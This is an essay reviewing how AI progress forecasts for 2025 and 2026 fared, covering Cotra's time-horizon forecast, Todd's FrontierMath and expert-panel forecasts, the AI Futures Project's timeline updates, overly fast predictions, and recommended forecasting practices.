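### Cotra's forecast of time horizons

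In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. At the long-run pace of slightly less than two doublings a year, the longest time horizon would have reached somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra's forecast was a little higher because the recent pace might have been faster.

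Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. The increase from Opus 4.5 amounted to more than half the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year. In March she called her forecasts for software much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, or a work week. If the year-end figure were the same, Cotra's first forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.7 and her revision too high by a factor of 2.5. METR's estimates for tasks this long are too uncertain to show which forecast was better.

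Extrapolating the recent trend would have done well here. In January, METR published a rate of 131 days per doubling for models since 2023. At that rate, a five-hour horizon grows to just over 40 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median was much closer to what the slower, long-run trend implied.

### FrontierMath and the expert panel

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes the same mistake in Todd's own forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. The faster rate continued, so those forecasts were too low.

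Some of Todd's forecasts were for LEAP, a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to put the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events). In August 2025, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

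His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, was 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% horizon to be three hours at the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which looked about right in October.

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate over 18 months, followed by AI experts, and finds that all three groups expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. This correction is useful, but a forecast that is off by a factor of three doesn't help much with planning for next year.

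He also blames his habit of thinking in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, which is close to the 0.81 gained from 10% to 20% and much more than the 0.20 gained from 10% to 12%. If someone sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects a score of 10% to rise by two points as well, their forecast will be far too low.

Using log-odds wouldn't have been enough to forecast FrontierMath accurately, however. The best score was 2% when the benchmark came out in late 2024, and OpenAI reported about 24% for o3 within a month. A straight line in log-odds from the first score to the 40.7% at the end of 2025 reaches nearly 90% by September 2026. Moving the starting point a month later, to o3's score, lowers that forecast to 55%.

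Todd's forecast for 2026 was too low, but Epoch AI's reviewer had forecast too high a score for 2025 on the same benchmark. He had expected the score to pass 50% that year and thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. In hindsight, he thought he had read too much into o3's jump and that the difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems models could solve.

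Panel results also need careful reading. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a report on the panel had given a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The institute corrected this after a critic pointed out that experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. The average expert predicted 23%. Someone could be quite sure that rapid progress was coming and still expect most of the panel to choose a different scenario.

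### Discoveries that no trend had dated

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important problems by October. He had given the September result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

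Forecasters couldn't have used benchmarks to predict when AI would first solve a Millennium problem. AI had solved none before September 2026, and an open problem has no record of partial scores to extend. FrontierMath tests problems with known answers, so a forecaster also needed to know how good a model must be at FrontierMath before it can prove something new. Todd had guessed that the gap between these two abilities would be large. Even someone who had correctly predicted the September FrontierMath score of 94% could still have kept the same low probability for a proof.

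Once models were solving most of FrontierMath, forecasters had good reason to raise their probability of a major proof in the next year or two, even without a formula for how much to raise it.

AI models don't yet solve this problem. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions about 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. When asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The strongest model was much better at choosing which of four methods would work, getting 79% right.

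All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by between five months and three years. This is partly because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, which leaves out slower ones that the models might have predicted too early.

### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, combines benchmarks with other evidence in its forecasts. Its model originally used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. The group defines this as the point when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved member Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

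By August, the group had become less satisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can greatly change the forecast date for automated coding. The group therefore added two other measures, revenue and coding uplift.

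Coding uplift is how many times as fast a company's engineers work with AI as without it. The group subtracts one from this number and estimates how long the result takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast, the result is 0.5, and two doublings raise it to 2, which means they work three times as fast. Coding uplift is closer to the event the group wants to predict, but companies have trouble measuring it.

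METR's November assessment of Anthropic implied that the company was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Even the most aggressive forecast that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made in August had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

They responded with several new forecasts of when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human AI researchers without AI.

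| What they extended or simulated | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Research speed-up for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

In the update, all the researchers now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

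The agreement between the dates is less impressive than the table suggests, because several methods rely on METR's assessment or on other information from Anthropic. If Anthropic's pace were 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, and AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.7.

The group got the February date by keeping only the small share of simulated futures in which AI research had already sped up by November. If those runs matched November for the wrong reasons, they are a poor guide to 2027. The group has looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion, and it found that runs that also matched a smaller speed-up in May gave later dates. The group has good reasons to forecast an earlier date than it did in August, but the exact month deserves little trust.

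### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone expected too little progress depends partly on when he checked. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that the benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been mostly right. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. By July they thought it was about 75%. A review that ended in December 2025 would have given a more balanced picture than Todd's, which covered most of a very fast year.

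ryan_greenblatt described another hope that failed. Before 2025, he had found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling and thought it might mean an eight-hour time horizon by that August. GPT-5's horizon, as METR first measured it, was 2 hours 17 minutes.

Some well-known predictions did much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 12 public forecasts by August, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce. The site looks for the most prominent predictions, so one in five isn't a typical success rate. The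 forecast that came true was about a test result, while the other four were broader claims about jobs or general intelligence.

People also choose which of their forecasts to show. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the three staff members who had agreed to share their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. All three did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated the pace of progress.

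This doesn't cancel the large underestimates for 2026, but it does mean that nobody has a fair sample of AI forecasts from which to calculate how often people predict progress that is too fast or too slow. Pessimistic forecasts can also be lost. Ge and colleagues projected that time horizons would reach a ceiling of a few hours, and that forecast is easy to score only because they published the curve.

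### Practices that would have helped

A forecasting question should specify who will run the test and how. The FrontierMath question in the 2025 survey used OpenAI's own result for o3, about 24%, as the starting score, but Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome, and o3 scored at most 18.7% on them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. Question writers can avoid some of these problems by naming a version, a scaffold and a replacement in case the benchmark breaks.

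Forecasters who can't decide between two rates of progress should publish a forecast for each, with its probability. For the end of 2026, the slow and fast trends in time horizons implied roughly 20 and 40 hours. Cotra's range included both, but most people quote only the median, and a single number between the two trends doesn't show why the forecast is uncertain.

Forecasters should also publish the numbers behind their charts. *AI 2027*'s graph of time horizons contained an error, so readers who had only the graph would have scored the wrong forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that 80% time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model behind the graph.

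Real-world events need to be forecast separately, using data about those events. Predicting RE-Bench scores well didn't help people predict revenue, nor would predicting FrontierMath scores well have let them predict when a proof would be found. For this reason, Epoch AI recommends collecting more measurements of AI's effects.

Sarma and colleagues say the field still has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust. They want independent groups to compare influential models with what happens, and they advise governments to decide in advance which events would make them change their plans, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own. By June 2026, agents could finish MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, but those tasks had unusually clear goals, so officials could argue about whether the condition had been met. A usable condition would specify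 the test, the required score and who decides whether it has been met.
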